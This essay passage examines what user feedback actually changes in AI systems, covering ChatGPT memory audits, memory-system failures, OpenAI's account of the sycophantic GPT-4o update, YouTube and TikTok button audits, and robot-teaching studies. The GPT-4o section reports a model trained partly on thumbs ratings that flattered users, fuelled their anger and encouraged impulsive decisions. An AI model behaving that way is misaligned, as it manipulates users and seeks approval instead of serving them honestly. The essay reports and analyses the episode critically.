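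Even so, the audits are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Dash and colleagues point out that OpenAI's documentation elsewhere says ChatGPT may save useful details without a request. A user who had read only the first description would not expect ChatGPT to save a passing remark. However, some of these users may have seen a notice when ChatGPT did so.

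Most of the notes were reasonably faithful to what people had written. The paper's headline figure, that 84% were "directly grounded" in the user's words, is based on word overlap, and a long chat history will contain many of a note's words by chance. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%. Their second test, in which another language model judged whether each note followed from the user's history, is a better guide. The model rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The researchers agreed with about 94% of its ratings in a sample of 50. Some of the unsupported notes may have been accurate, because they drew on uploaded files that the judging model could not see.

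The weaker notes tended to present a single request as a fact about the person. When someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Zaman and Hoque found a more serious version in health conversations, where memory recorded temporary symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. A request to convert one bridge report to metric could likewise become "User prefers metric units". A notice saying only that memory has changed would be true but would hide the mistake, so the engineer needs to see the text of the note.

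### Notes that exist but don't help

A system can also store a correct note and still answer wrongly later. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-source memory systems (Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem) to find where they lose information. Each system received short texts in one conversation and answered questions about them in another. For each wrong answer, a language model searched the stored notes and those retrieved for that question, then assigned the error to one of four causes: the system never stored the information, dropped a critical detail while summarising it, stored it properly but failed to retrieve it, or retrieved the right note but reasoned wrongly from it.

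Most failures came from summarising or retrieval. One text described a man who builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system recorded that he builds the figures and tracks his motivation, but lost the threshold. In another case, a woman writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. Garg and colleagues judged that the stored notes held enough to recover this rule, but the system retrieved only a vaguer note about "certain visits to places". The model then answered "maybe" when it should have said no.

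Complete failures to store were rare except in Mem0, which skipped details in longer texts. But the test for storage was lenient, counting any trace of the information even if the system had attached it to the wrong person. A chatbot could often have truthfully said "saved" when the system had already lost the part that mattered. For example, the engineer's instruction "Use metric units except for American clients" might be stored as "prefers metric units", and the next American client would get a report in metres.

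None of the remedies Garg and colleagues tried fixed the whole problem. Retrieving more notes per question helped when the answer required several notes, but did little when the summary had dropped a condition. Using a stronger language model inside the memory system didn't generally help and sometimes made results worse. Storing every conversation word for word prevented any loss from summarising, but made it harder to find all the relevant pieces when they were spread over several conversations.

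The researchers designed these texts to expose weaknesses, and none of the four systems is ChatGPT's, so the experiment shows what can go wrong but not how often it does in a commercial product. OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT, too, can remember what users tell it without complying. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives a 2026 score of 82.8% for recalling facts and 71.3% for following preferences. The scores come from different tests, so the gap is only suggestive.

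### What a ChatGPT user can check now

Both audits cover the older saved memories. OpenAI has since moved to revising memory in the background, partly because the old notes went out of date and contradicted one another. Thurrott quotes the company's example of a user whose memory contained both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Background revision can fix this, but because it happens later, there is no obvious moment to show a notice. AI Toolbox's *How to Manage ChatGPT Memory* (2026), a guide from a software vendor, says ChatGPT rarely confirms when it has saved something. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user who had relied on saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" called the change disruptive.

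According to The Decoder, instead of notices, users get the memory summary, where each entry has the options "Make a correction" and "Don't mention this again". The second label leaves it unclear whether ChatGPT deletes the information or only stops mentioning it. When OpenAI introduced memory, it warned in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that deleting the chat a note came from doesn't necessarily remove the note.

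The memory sources shown with an answer are more useful for checking a promise about the future. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* explains that they show what ChatGPT used to personalise that answer, and that the user can edit or delete it there. If next month's tunnel report is in metres and the sources include the engineer's preference, that is fairly good evidence that the correction lasted. If the preference is missing from the sources, that proves little, since the list may be incomplete.

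The engineer could get better evidence by requesting the same report several times in ordinary new chats and several times in unpersonalised temporary chats, without mentioning units. According to AI Toolbox, a temporary chat still uses existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. Metres in the ordinary chats and feet in the unpersonalised ones would point to something stored for this user. If both produced metres, the model may use metres by default for such reports, regardless of the correction.

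## What can people find out when their feedback is pooled with everyone else's?

Comparing ordinary chats with unpersonalised ones can reveal a stored note, but it can't show the effect of the engineer's thumbs-down on the bridge report. Any effect would be on a model that everyone uses, and the engineer has no copy trained without the rating to compare it with.

### Why one rating leaves no trace

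A company may filter a rating out before training, for example as spam. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what can happen to the ratings that remain. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In simplified form,

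total reward = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ

where each r is an answer's score on one signal and each a is the importance the company gives that signal. Thumbs from a huge number of users feed into a single r. OpenAI also tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one new model. If next month's version writes the report in metres, the cause could be the ratings, another signal or a new set of example answers.

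To isolate the effect of the engineer's rating, OpenAI would have to train the model twice, with and without it, and the difference would probably be smaller than the chance variation between two training runs. Leaving out all the ratings would be much more informative, so a company can truthfully tell the group more about its combined effect than it can tell any one member about their own.

| | What it could tell one contributor | What it could tell the group |
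|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Whether it kept the rating, and which version it trained on it | How many ratings it collected, discarded and used |
| **Change** | Whether the new version answers the same request differently | How often the old and new versions make the error |
| **Cause** | Only that the rating was one of many | What the ratings changed, if it also trained a version without them |
| **No change** | The rule that excluded the rating | Which requests it turned down, and why |

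A company that separates ratings from user IDs, as Anthropic does, could give an individual contributor few of these answers. A receipt code that only the user keeps might let the company provide more of them, though with somewhat less privacy.

### The ratings behind the flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

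Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Ratings could have this effect without anyone asking for a flattering chatbot, if many people, each judging a single answer, were slightly more likely to approve of one that agreed with them.

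OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to test the update on a small number of users before release. A test based on users' approval was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to seek approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

People who had rated answers learned from this that their ratings had affected the model, and roughly in which direction, but not by how much. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, in which each change "may have played a part", and gave no estimate for the ratings alone. Its two posts also leave unclear how it used ratings before this update. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as something the company routinely uses to teach its models, while the second describes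 the reward based on them as new in this update. Both can be true if earlier versions used ratings in another way, but someone who pressed thumbs-down in 2024 can't tell whether or how that rating was used. Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

The withdrawal put users back on the previous version. This removed the flattery from ChatGPT, along with anything useful the model had learned from the new signal.

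### Testing YouTube's buttons from outside

Outsiders can measure what feedback does if enough users cooperate. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied YouTube this way for Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. YouTube's feedback buttons are supposed to change recommendations for the person who presses them, so their effect should be easier to see than that of a chatbot rating.

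In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. For four groups, the button sent YouTube different feedback: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from their watch history. For a control group it sent nothing, and the sixth group never saw the button. Between December 2021 and June 2022 the experiment had 22,722 participants, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video.

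The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. Research assistants judged 44,434 of these pairs, and a recommendation counted as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The researchers then compared each group's rate of bad recommendations with the control group's to calculate the share of bad recommendations that each button prevented.

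Liu, Wu and Resnick tested the same buttons in August 2022 and got very different results. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), simulated accounts watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic, then tried 40 times to get rid of it, using the same method each time. The researchers measured the topic's share of the homepage before and after.

| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
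|---|---|---|
| **Don't recommend channel** | 43% | 49% |
| **Remove from watch history** | 29% | 77% |
| **Dislike** | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| **Not interested** | 11% | 88% |

"Not interested" ranked first in Liu and colleagues' study but last in Mozilla's. The most likely reason is that Liu and colleagues' simulated accounts clicked it repeatedly on one topic and watched nothing else in between, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each and otherwise used YouTube normally. Liu and colleagues' figure also covers only the homepage. In the list beside a playing video, none of the methods they tested had a significant effect, and Mozilla also found the buttons less effective there. Mozilla's figures are probably closer to what an ordinary user gets from an occasional click.

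An ordinary user could hardly notice an effect of that size. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, about 2.3% of recommendations in the control group were bad. If "Not interested" prevents 11% of them, a person who sees 100 recommendations will get about 2.0 bad ones instead of 2.3. Even the best button would only reduce the number to 1.3. The 2.0 and 1.3 are rough estimates, because the percentages prevented come from pairs that Mozilla had picked out as more likely to be bad. Comparing thousands of people in randomly assigned groups can reveal such a difference.

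Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports a survey of 2,757 volunteers, who were probably more dissatisfied with YouTube than most users. Among those who had used the controls, 39.3% thought their recommendations hadn't changed at all, 27.6% thought they had, and 23.0% described mixed results. Mozilla invited people to take the survey when they installed the extension, so the answers can't be used to find out how many people imagine an update. The control group, whose button did nothing, would otherwise have been ideal for this.

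YouTube objected that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", in a statement quoted by 9to5Google. This is a fair objection to Mozilla's measure, which counted a similar video from a different channel as a failure, and Mozilla acknowledges in its methodology that one click perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic. But the objection doesn't explain why people whose button sent "Don't recommend channel" still got about 0.1% of their later recommendations from the rejected channel, compared with 0.4% in the control group. Mozilla asked YouTube to label each button with what it will do, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", instead of with the opinion it sends.

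Both sets of data are more than four years old, and the buttons have changed since. Oberoi (2026), in *YouTube's war on the Dislike button appears to be far from over*, reports that YouTube has removed the dislike button from Shorts, its short videos. On regular videos, YouTube was hiding the button only on a user's own uploads, according to Google's confirmation in Schenck (2026), *Put down your pitchforks*. Oberoi had reported that change two days earlier without this limit.

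In a newer audit of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied an account's viewing history onto new accounts so that they could give identical accounts different feedback. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". When accounts later started watching the topic again, it returned in 5 of 15 runs for those that had used the button and 11 of 15 for those that had only skipped. A person who starts watching cooking videos again may want them back. Kaplan and colleagues add that a statistically clear effect can still fall short of what users expect.

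Results like these may not hold for long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that the situation had changed significantly when researchers repeated an earlier audit after three years. Data the researchers obtained under European privacy law also suggested that TikTok may have ignored some of their test accounts' likes and follows.

### Asking the public about OpenAI's rules

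A company can also pool people's opinions to revise its written rules, which makes the result easier to inspect. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not comment on the Spec directly.

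OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. That doesn't mean that 80% of people endorse the Spec. The figure may also be too high, because the model had already been trained partly on human preference data and could have ranked answers people like higher even where the Spec didn't call for it.

Where the rankings differed, OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' views. In one method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. In another, a model proposed changes and kept those that improved agreement. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. According to a summary by LLMBase, an AI news site, one adopted change concerned political content for a broad audience,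 and the two areas where OpenAI did not adopt changes were political content tailored to particular people and erotica for adults.

OpenAI explained that its reviewers had to consider risks the survey could not capture, such as mass political manipulation. It added that participants had judged each issue in isolation, for example erotica without considering children's safety. Participants who disagree can at least see what OpenAI decided and argue with its reasons. The company also published the survey data so that others can analyse it.

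Participants still can't trace their own influence, and OpenAI never asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Someone who ranked an answer low for being long-winded could have helped produce a rule about its politics. A new sentence in the Spec also doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec much better than they had in May 2024 but still had significant room for improvement.

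### Does blocking a false answer correct it?

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, wanted something much more specific than a rater does. He had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence, but it got his home town and his number of sons right.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and got what noyb (2025), the Vienna privacy organisation representing him, calls a "template-answer". In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority under the GDPR, the European data protection law. Article 5(1)(d) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about Holmen.

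By then ChatGPT had stopped telling the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) attributes this to a new version that searches the web when someone asks about a person. The search gives the model better text to work from, but whatever produced the false answer may still be in the weights. Holmen can check what ChatGPT says about him today, which is more than most contributors can do, but he can't tell whether the story would return if the search failed or someone worded the question differently.

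noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* describes an earlier case in which a public figure asked OpenAI to correct a wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the data. It said it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but only by blocking everything about that person. Such a block fails on what researchers who study edited facts call locality, because it also removes true answers.

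noyb argues that hiding false data does not correct it, since the GDPR covers data a company processes internally as well as data it shows to others. An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, defends a different approach, which it credits to the data protection authorities of Hamburg and the United Kingdom. They concentrate on what an AI system outputs and on the risks of each use, and pay less attention to what happens inside the model. On that view a block or a web search could be an adequate remedy, provided it works for every reasonable wording of the question.

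A practical advantage of the output-based approach is that people can test whether a company has complied. The fine-tuning that noyb requests might not work reliably, and the experiments on negation neglect suggest that training a model on denials of the murder story could even reinforce that story. But a filter or search helps only while the company keeps it in place, so somebody would have to repeat the test after each update.

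No authority has settled the question, and noyb still listed the case as pending on 24 November 2026. The last entry in noyb's listing, from June 2025, records that the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority, although noyb had argued in its complaint that OpenAI's Irish office had no real say over the model.

### What companies have to disclose

The people in these four cases learned very different things.

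| Case | What they learned about change | What they learned about the lack of it | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **YouTube buttons** | Average effects, from outside researchers | Most unwanted recommendations continued | YouTube: the controls don't filter topics |
| **GPT-4o ratings** | Ratings had become a reward signal in an update that OpenAI withdrew | Nothing about unused ratings | Ratings can favour agreeable answers |
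| **Model Spec** | Which rules OpenAI would revise | Which proposals it did not adopt | Principle, risk and feasibility |
| **Holmen** | The false story stopped | Nothing certain about the weights | A standard reply |

The Model Spec exercise was the only case in which the company itself gave contributors an account of the requests it had rejected. It was also the only case in which the company had set out to collect opinions and publish the outcome.

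Release notes could do some of this for ordinary ratings. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations. This commitment is voluntary and concerns what a new version does, so OpenAI could keep it without saying which complaints the version was meant to address.

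The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, although noyb accuses OpenAI of not honouring it. A copy might show the engineer that OpenAI still has the thumbs-down, but not what happened to it in training. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Users as a group can learn from it what kinds of data went into a model, but not how any of that data changed the model's behaviour.

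## How can a learner show what it understands while it is being taught?

People who rated ChatGPT's answers or clicked YouTube's buttons could find out what their feedback had done only afterwards, and mostly from someone else. A robot that learns from a person in the same room can show during the lesson what it has learned, so the teacher can use this to choose the next example. Researchers can also look up what the robot has learned at any point and check whether the teacher's impression is right.

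In an early example, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) studied reinforcement learners that received their rewards from a person. When a learner used its gaze to show what it was about to do, people gave more informative rewards and it learned faster. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) points out that in this setting the learner acts while the person watches. When a person teaches by demonstration, the person acts and the robot watches, so the teacher sees nothing of what the robot has learned. Huang and colleagues therefore had the robot indicate, before each demonstration, what it expected the teacher to do.

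### A guess before each demonstration

The task is to sort objects into bins by a rule that only the teacher knows. The robot starts with a list of possible rules and a probability for each, which together make up its belief. In the experiments with people the list had 1,024 entries, each giving different weights to features such as how close a bin is and whether its shape matches the object's. After each demonstration the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

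new belief in a rule ∝ old belief in the rule × probability of the demonstration if that rule is right

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the robot rescales the results so they add up to 1. Because teachers make mistakes, the robot treats a demonstration that breaks a rule as unlikely under that rule, but not impossible.

Suppose there are only two rules and two bins, and the robot begins with a belief of 0.9 in "nearest bin" and 0.1 in "same shape". The teacher picks up a round block lying beside the square bin and carries it to the round bin. That choice has a probability of 0.2 if the rule is "nearest bin" and 0.9 if it is "same shape". Multiplying each belief by its probability gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the belief in "nearest bin" falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.09) = 0.67. A second demonstration of the same kind lowers it to 0.31.

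The teacher doesn't see these numbers. When the teacher picks up the next object, the robot calculates how likely each bin is, weighting each rule by its belief in that rule, and indicates the more likely bin. At the start, for example, the nearest bin has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The robot also moves faster when the bin it indicates has a higher probability.

| Demonstrations so far | Belief in "nearest bin" | Bin the robot indicates for another such block | Speed, as a share of the maximum |
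|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.90 | Nearest | 73% |
| **One** | 0.67 | Nearest | 57% |
| **Two** | 0.31 | Same shape | 68% |

The robot's visible guess changes only after the second demonstration. After the first, it still indicates the wrong bin, so the teacher could easily conclude that the demonstration had no effect. The teacher would then miss the update, because the only sign of it is that the robot moves more slowly.

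Unlike a chatbot's promise to remember, this signal depends directly on what the robot has learned, because the robot computes it from its current belief, which the demonstrations have updated. But each guess covers only the object in the teacher's hand. A robot that has wrongly learned to choose the nearest bin will still guess correctly when that bin also has the right shape, so a teacher who picks only such objects will overestimate what the robot has learned.

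### Better teaching, or a better estimate

Huang and colleagues first tested the guesses with simulated teachers, which kept track of what the learner probably knew and chose the most useful next example. The learner differed from what these teachers assumed in one of three ways: it started biased towards a wrong rule, it ignored one of the three features that mattered, or it learned a separate rule for each bin. Only the biased learner could learn the task, and the guesses improved teaching only for that learner. In most cases, though, simulated teachers that saw the guesses tracked the learner's performance accurately, while those that didn't greatly overestimated it. The most sophisticated simulated teacher had a list of possible learners that included the real one, an advantage that people don't have.

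The researchers then recruited 87 people on Mechanical Turk to teach an on-screen learner to sort objects into three bins. The objects formed two rings around the bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. When a participant clicked on an object, the learner moved to the bin it guessed and stated the guess. The object then went to the correct bin, and the learner said whether it had been wrong. Each person taught the task twice, first without guesses and then with them, and tried to use as few examples as possible.

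To compare what teachers thought with what the learner could do, the researchers used a measure called mental model discrepancy:

discrepancy = teacher's rating of how well the learner knows a rule − learner's actual performance on that rule

The teacher's rating and the learner's performance both run from 0 to 1, and performance is the average probability the learner gives to the correct bin. If the rating is 0.8 and the performance is 0.5, the discrepancy is +0.3 and the teacher overestimates the learner. A negative discrepancy means the teacher underestimates the learner. Agreement on a rating scale isn't a probability, so a discrepancy of exactly zero has no special meaning. A change in the same person's discrepancy from one lesson to the next is more informative.

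| Learner | Effect of guesses on what it finally learned | Effect on the teacher's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Started with all rules equally likely** | None found | Closer to the truth for both rules |
| **Strongly favoured the nearest bin** | Better | No significant change |
| **Could not take shape into account** | Worse | Closer to the truth for the shape rule |

Teachers of the biased learner saw it head for the nearest bin when they picked up outer-ring objects, and responded with more outer-ring examples, which it needed. Teachers of the learner that couldn't use shape did the same, and also gave more examples overall. Huang and colleagues think these teachers persisted until they realised the learner would never get it. This learner ended up performing worse than it did without the guesses. It may have been able to fit the extra outer-ring examples only by giving up part of the nearest-bin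 rule, which it could have learned, but the study didn't test this explanation.

The guesses therefore helped learning only when a bias was hindering it and more examples could correct that bias. With the learner that lacked a feature, the guesses took up the teacher's time and made the learner worse, but they gave the teacher a more accurate view of that learner's limits. This could matter more than a few points of performance to someone deciding whether to let a robot work unsupervised.

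The lesson with guesses always came second, because people who saw the guesses first would have learned how the learner works and used that knowledge in the other lesson. Some of the benefit could therefore come from practice. But practice alone is unlikely to explain why results improved with one learner, worsened with another and stayed the same with the third.

### Mistaking a glance for a nod

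Huang and colleagues used gaze on a physical robot, because it interrupts the teacher less than speech. Seventeen students taught the sorting task to a PR2, a research robot with a movable head. The robot started with the bias towards the nearest bin, and in the second lesson it turned its head towards the bin it expected. The researchers didn't explain the movement, to see whether people would understand it naturally.

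Nine of the 17 people realised that the gaze had to do with the robot's belief about the rule. The others thought the robot was looking at the place the object had come from, or acknowledging the demonstration. When the robot looked at the bin in front of it, the movement resembled a nod. Those who took the gaze as an acknowledgement missed that the robot was looking where it expected them to put the object, which sometimes showed that it had not yet learned the rule.

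In the lesson with gaze, the nine people who understood taught the robot more and chose more outer-ring objects. Their estimates of what the robot knew improved only for the nearest-bin rule. For the eight who misunderstood, the gaze made no significant difference to any of these measures. Yet they too said it was easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. This evidence is weak because it comes from only eight people, who answered several questions, and both results only just reached significance. If this holds up, the gaze made these people feel better informed even though it did not measurably improve their estimates of what the robot knew.

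Almost nobody noticed that the head moved at different speeds. In the worked example, a teacher who missed the speed would have seen no sign of the first demonstration's effect. The online study compared variable speed with fixed speed and found no significant difference in how people taught or how much the learner learned. However, people tended to overestimate how well the fixed-speed learner understood the shape rule.

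A robot can appear to be learning when it isn't. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) rated 20 robot-teaching studies on how closely the robot's updates follow the teaching. Their scale runs from robots that never update, to those that update once after the lesson, to those that update at intervals during it, to those that update continuously. They rated each study once for what the robot did and once for how it would look to the teacher.

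In three of the studies, scripted movements, gaze and quick reactions made a robot seem to adapt when it was not updating. Teachers responded by exaggerating their actions and adjusting their timing, which had no effect on what the robot would do later. In three other studies, the robots did learn continuously, but they also took feedback from people at particular moments. No robot learned only by continuous updating, and the one that seemed closest to it gave that impression only through its gaze. The second set of ratings, which covers what teachers perceived, is less certain than the first because Dallas and colleagues inferred it from how each study conveyed the robot's updates. The 20 papers came from a single reference list, so they show that the illusion occurs but not how common it is.

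In one of the studies, a robot adapted quickly during the session and also updated more slowly offline. According to Dallas and colleagues, teachers experienced the two as one continuous process. Chatbot users may also fail to distinguish fast changes from slow ones, like the ChatGPT user who thought an improvement within one conversation would last.

Dallas and colleagues recommend matching a robot's cues to its actual learning. The PR2's gaze did match its learning, but about half the students still misread it. An accurate signal also needs either an explanation or a form that is hard to misread, like the spoken-style guesses in the online study.

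### Watching the robot or reading a display

Gaze is one of many ways a robot can reveal what it has learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) divides them into implicit and explicit communication. Communication is implicit when the teacher infers what the robot has learned from its ordinary behaviour. For example, a person who pushes a robot arm towards a table and feels it push back may conclude that it hasn't learned the task. Communication is explicit when the robot turns what it has learned into a signal for the teacher, such as a marker on a screen, a vibration or a sentence. The PR2's gaze falls between the two because it was a deliberate signal that looked like ordinary behaviour.

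Implicit communication needs no extra equipment, but how well it works depends on how the robot learns. If the robot collects many corrections and updates once, the teacher can't tell which correction caused a change. A method that needs fewer corrections gives the teacher fewer chances to watch the robot, so more efficient learning can be harder to follow. Some methods try to help the robot learn efficiently while also showing the teacher what it has learned. For example, a robot that has learned to grasp a chair leg but not where to put it can show the teacher two possible movements and ask which is better. If both movements grasp the leg in the same way but carry it to different places, the teacher can also see which part the robot has learned.

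Habibian and colleagues compared the two kinds of communication in an experiment. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by physically guiding it whenever it went wrong. The arm started with some training, but not enough for the whole task. The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and reset the arm before each one. In the implicit condition, people had only the arm's movements to go by. In the second, a computer screen showed a simulated arm with a coloured sphere at the next point the robot planned to reach, green if the robot was confident and red if it was unsure. In the third, an augmented-reality headset showed the planned points in the real workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed the person's wrist when the robot was unsure.

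The robot measured its confidence by comparing the actions proposed by several models trained on the same corrections. It counted as confident if the actions were close together and as unsure if they differed by more than a set amount.

| | Movements only | Screen | Headset and wristband |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrections aimed at the step the robot was attempting** | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| **Error in reaching the chair parts after teaching** | Highest | Lower | Lowest |
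| **Rated trust, compared with movements only** | – | Higher | No significant difference |

People who had only the robot's movements to judge from misjudged its goal 35% of the time. In one case, the arm was reaching for the left-most chair leg, and the person "corrected" it by moving it to the right-most one. A correction like this teaches the robot something the person never meant to teach, and the person has no way to notice.

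The difference in how often people misread the robot is large and easy to explain. The difference in the robot's error is harder to interpret, because Habibian and colleagues describe the group of models only for the two conditions with displays, where the robot averaged the models' proposals. If the robot in the implicit condition relied on a single model, that could explain part of its larger error. The difference in error between the screen and the headset must have another cause, since both used the same learning method.

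People preferred the screen, although the robot learned more accurately with the headset. Several found the headset heavy and uncomfortable, while others complained that the screen made them look away from the robot. The higher trust ratings for the screen may have been justified, since the robot learned better with the screen than without it. But nobody tested whether people trusted the robot less on the steps it got wrong, so the ratings don't show that their trust was calibrated.

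A confidence signal would have been misleading on its own. Models trained on the same few corrections can all agree on a wrong point, which would turn the sphere green. The biased learner in Huang and colleagues' study was also most confident when it was most wrong. Its guess about the next bin exposed the mistake, as the position of the sphere could here. Showing the robot's next action alongside its confidence lets the teacher see where the robot is unsure and also catch errors it makes confidently.

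### Learning from people who respond to the display

People behave differently once a robot shows what it has inferred, and the robot has to account for this. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) studied robot arms that help a person reach for an object while the person steers with a gamepad. The robot infers which object the person wants. In some trials it displayed its belief as percentages, such as 50% for one object, 35% for another and 15% for the last. In an online survey of 25 people and a study of 10 people with a real robot arm, participants steered less when they could see the percentages.

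Hoegerman and colleagues then changed how the robot interprets steering. Their method assumes that people try to keep down a cost, which for each possible goal is roughly

cost = change in distance to the goal + b × effort of steering

where b is the probability that the robot displays for that goal. If the display already gives the fork a high probability, a person who wants the fork has little reason to keep steering. Letting go therefore counts as evidence that the robot is right, and continued steering counts as evidence that it is wrong. In a test with 12 people and three kitchen tasks, this version needed less steering than the same display with the old method, and less than a robot without a display.

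The paper also concludes that people intervene more when the robot is wrong, but the results it reports for the first two studies are totals, which show only that people steered less overall. The design also means that someone who lets go of the gamepad because they misread the display or are distracted unintentionally confirms the robot's guess, and the robot then takes more control. If half the users misread a signal, as they did with the PR2's gaze, a robot that treats a lack of input as approval could become more confident in its mistakes.

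Another way to help a teacher is to compare what the robot learned with what the teacher meant to teach. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried this with 150 people who taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle. In each of up to 25 turns, participants laid out three tokens and wrote down what they intended to show. The robot ignored the words and learned only from the tokens. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three different shapes taught it that shapes should differ. A language model matched the written intention to the possible lessons, and a separate on-screen "supervisor" gave feedback based on a mismatch score:

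mismatch = 1 − (intended lessons that the robot learned ÷ all lessons that the robot learned)

If someone wants to teach "large" but lays out three small tokens, the robot learns "small" and the mismatch is 1. The mismatch is also 1 if the robot learns nothing. The formula does not count intended lessons that the robot missed. Suppose someone means to show different shapes and different colours, but the tokens differ only in colour. By the formula, that person should score 0, a perfect match, but the paper's worked example gives 0.5.

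People who received this feedback taught the robot 80.9% of what it could learn, compared with 73.4% for people told only whether the robot had learned anything in the last turn, and 68.3% for people who got no feedback from the supervisor. The advantage over no feedback is fairly clear, but the advantage over the simpler feedback only just reached significance in a one-sided test. Everyone also saw the robot attempt the puzzle after every five turns, so even the people who got no feedback from the supervisor had some view of what it had learned.

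The better teachers didn't feel that they understood the robot any better. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learns, people with the intention-based feedback averaged 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. According to the abstract, the feedback improved understanding, but that conclusion is based on how well people taught. These teachers may have learned what worked without being able to explain why. By contrast, the students who misread the PR2's gaze felt that they understood more but taught no better. These results suggest that teachers' own ratings are a poor measure of how well they understand a learner.

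*Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (Losey, 2025) describes a method that judges a robot's signals by how they affect people's teaching. The robot adjusts its signals to maximise the mutual information between the teacher's actions and what the robot has learned, which measures how much one reveals about the other. A signal is helping if teachers switch to the part of the task that the robot gets wrong, but not if they teach the same way whatever it has learned. In one system from Losey's group, air-filled bags around a robot arm inflate under the teacher's hands when the robot is unsure, so the teacher can feel the signal without looking away.

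Losey reports an analysis in which such signals aren't worthwhile when performance has little room to improve or when the person struggles to interpret them. Huang and colleagues' learner without shape is another case. People interpreted its signal well enough but responded by teaching something it couldn't learn. A display that also listed the features the robot can use might have spared them the extra demonstrations.

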